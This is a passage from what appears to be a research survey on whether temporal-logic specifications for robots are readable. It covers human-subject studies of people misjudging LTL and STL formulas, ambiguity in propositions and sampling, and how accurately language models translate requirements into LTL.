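Researchers have made learned constraints readable mainly by restricting their inputs or form. Malik and colleagues use a network that takes only position as input, so anyone can plot it as a curve. Chou and colleagues fit boxes, and Baert and colleagues learn logical rules. Each restriction requires someone to know in advance which features or kinds of rule matter.

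Formulas can become unreadable too. Neider and Roy warn that this can happen when a formula merely lists how the examples differ.

### What happened when people checked formulas

*STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal-logic methods as interpretable. None had tested the claim on anyone but its authors. Siu and colleagues then tested it on 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant judged 30 cases of a capture-the-flag game on a grid. Each case gave the starting positions and an STL formula. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfies the formula wins, whether some of these plans lose, or whether no plan satisfies it.

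The average score was 45%. In half of the cases every plan wins, so a participant who always gave that answer would have scored about 50%. People usually recognised these cases but mostly failed to notice when a formula allowed a loss, which is the more dangerous mistake. Familiarity with formal methods helped a little, but participants who had it were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Showing the formula as indented English or as a decision tree made no significant difference, although people preferred the English.

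Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to improve on this by having people work through examples. Fifty-five participants each judged whether each of ten formulas was valid. One group just answered. The other two first had to draw runs that satisfied the formula, three wins before answering "valid" or one loss before answering "invalid", and a program checked the runs for one of these groups. The group that just answered was right 62% of the time, and the other two were right 66% and 67% of the time. The difference was not significant, even though drawing roughly doubled the time people spent.

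Drawing may have directed attention to the wrong runs, since three winning runs do not prove that a formula rules out losing ones. On invalid formulas, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn runs that satisfied the formula. One participant instead imagined that the robot was trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could search for such edge cases and show them to people.

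Nobody checked a reward in either experiment, so the results don't show whether structured outputs are easier to read and check than rewards. They do refute the stronger claim that formal specifications are inherently readable.

LTL's operators are part of the difficulty. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began *Little Tricky Logic* after a roboticist made a mistake explaining LTL in a talk and nobody in the audience noticed. They tested students on a logic course and 29 researchers who had used LTL. The researchers got 15% of the translations from LTL into English wrong and 28% of those from English into LTL. In the larger of two student groups, the figures were 23% and 47%.

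Many people forget that "until" requires its second part to happen, so they would think that a robot that never moves satisfies ¬door U key. When people wrote formulas, their most common mistake was leaving out G. Without G, ¬wet requires only that the robot be dry at the first step.

Judging a single run seems to be easier than judging every run a formula allows. Siu and colleagues reanalysed Greenman and colleagues' data and found that Greenman's participants matched formulas to single runs more accurately than Siu's participants judged whole formulas, although Greenman's participants had all studied LTL. This favours learners like Roy and Huang's, which query a person about one run at a time.

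Good explanations can help. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) tested explanations of learned logic programs for choosing informative measurements, for example to find a clog in a water system. People who read explanations written by experts did better than people who had none, but explanations written by a language model made no difference.

### Who decides what counts as wet

Even someone who knows the operators well can misread a formula if its propositions do not mean what their names suggest. Tumova and colleagues give the example "the robot is at a safe distance from a human". Someone has to choose that distance, and if they choose five centimetres, a robot that nearly brushes against people will pass every check. Ordinary words can be ambiguous too. In *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration*, some participants who wrote that objects "cluster"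 around a corner of a box always placed them against the walls, while others only placed them nearby.

The meaning of a formula also depends on when the labels are recorded. As Tumova and colleagues explain, a program can record a new set of labels whenever one of them changes, or read the labels at fixed intervals. Their office robot has to be in the meeting room at the next step after the kitchen. The next step is the next place with different labels under the first method, but one second later if the labels are read every second. With readings every second, a robot that crosses a puddle in half a second, between two readings, also satisfies G ¬wet.

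Methods such as Prob-IRM can partly make up for random sensor errors, but a bad definition is wrong every time, and a model checker does not detect it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a checker using a wrong formula can give false assurance by reporting no violations for an unsafe plan.

### Language models that write formulas

Large language models can now suggest both propositions and formulas from a sentence. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) splits this job into finding the phrases that stand for propositions, translating the logic that connects them, and linking each phrase to a condition that a robot can check. In the paper's warehouse scenario, "look for the glass for alcoholic beverage" has to become a search for the object "wine glass".

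When placeholders replaced the phrases, a specially trained model translated the logic correctly every time. Linking the phrases was much harder, and in the warehouse three general models linked between 14% and 34% of them correctly. These were small models, the newest from 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

With all the steps combined, the best system reached 46% in the warehouse. Even this figure looks too high, because at most 13% of the warehouse sentences had all their phrases linked correctly. The 46% equals the system's score for accepting one good run and rejecting one bad run, a test that a wrong formula can pass by luck.

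The logic was easy because all the sentences followed 43 templates. Later tests used harder logic:

- Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, took 15 requirements from software documents. The models had to invent the propositions themselves.
- *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) used 112 requirements from two aerospace systems.
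- Bayat and colleagues generated random formulas, turned them into English and asked models to recover them. They repeated the test with instructions for a robot moving between coloured regions.
- *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a specialised system that also has to interpret each sentence in its context.

| Test | Model | Formulas with the right meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb and Ochoa | Six general models, one attempt | 63% to 83% |
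| *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* | GPT-4o | 44% |
| Bayat and colleagues, placeholders | Five general models | 45% to 68% |
| Bayat and colleagues, coloured regions | Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% |
| *NeuroNL2LTL* | Specialised system | 28% |

The rows are not directly comparable. Newcomb and Ochoa chose only 15 requirements and graded the answers by hand. Bayat and colleagues used random formulas, some far more complicated than anything a person would ask of a robot, and accuracy fell as the formulas grew. Still, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found no study with an error rate below 10% on open-ended tasks. Checking the syntax catches few of these errors, since 94% of the specialised system's formulas were well formed.

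Some wrong formulas look convincing. One of Newcomb and Ochoa's requirements allows a manual override except under two special conditions, e and h. GPT-5 mini wrote

G( (a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p ),

where a means that the automatic mode is active and p that the override is allowed. This formula requires the override to be available in normal conditions, but it doesn't forbid it when e or h holds. Only 17% of all the models' attempts at this requirement were correct. A reader who checks only the normal case, as many of Siu and colleagues' participants may have done, would approve it.

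Badly formed propositions accounted for 29 of the errors that Newcomb and Ochoa counted. The models also tended to define opposites as separate propositions, such as "connection successful" and "connection unsuccessful". A checker that treats the two as independent will consider runs in which both are true at once. Newcomb and Ochoa recommend that a person either define the propositions beforehand or revise them before using the formula.

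As a safeguard, Bayat and colleagues use fixed rules to translate the formula back into English and require the user to confirm the result. Greenman and colleagues found that people read LTL better than they write it, which supports this idea, but Siu and colleagues' participants did no better with English text than with symbols. Bayat and colleagues have not yet measured how many errors their users catch.

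### What a yes-or-no rule discards

Under the formula F door ∧ G ¬wet, a dry run of four moves is no better than a dry run of 400, and one wet step is as bad as an hour in the puddle. A reward of −1 per move and −3 per wet step ranks all of these runs. It is as short as the formula, and it also specifies that avoiding a wet step is worth up to three extra moves. If someone blocks the dry route, no run satisfies the formula, but the reward still determines which route is best. *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* acknowledges a similar limit, since its strict rules do not capture mere preferences.

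STL margins restore some of this information, but they can also bring back trade-offs that nobody chose. Suppose plan A keeps the robot 0.3 metres from the wet cell and leaves two hours of battery, while plan B keeps it 0.5 metres away and leaves 0.4 hours. Each plan's score is its smaller margin, so A scores 0.3 and B scores 0.4, and B ranks higher. If we measure distance in centimetres instead, A scores 2 and B still scores 0.4, so A ranks higher. Tumova and colleagues mention weighted STL, in which the user states how important each part of the formula is, but the user then has to choose weights, just as when adding rewards.
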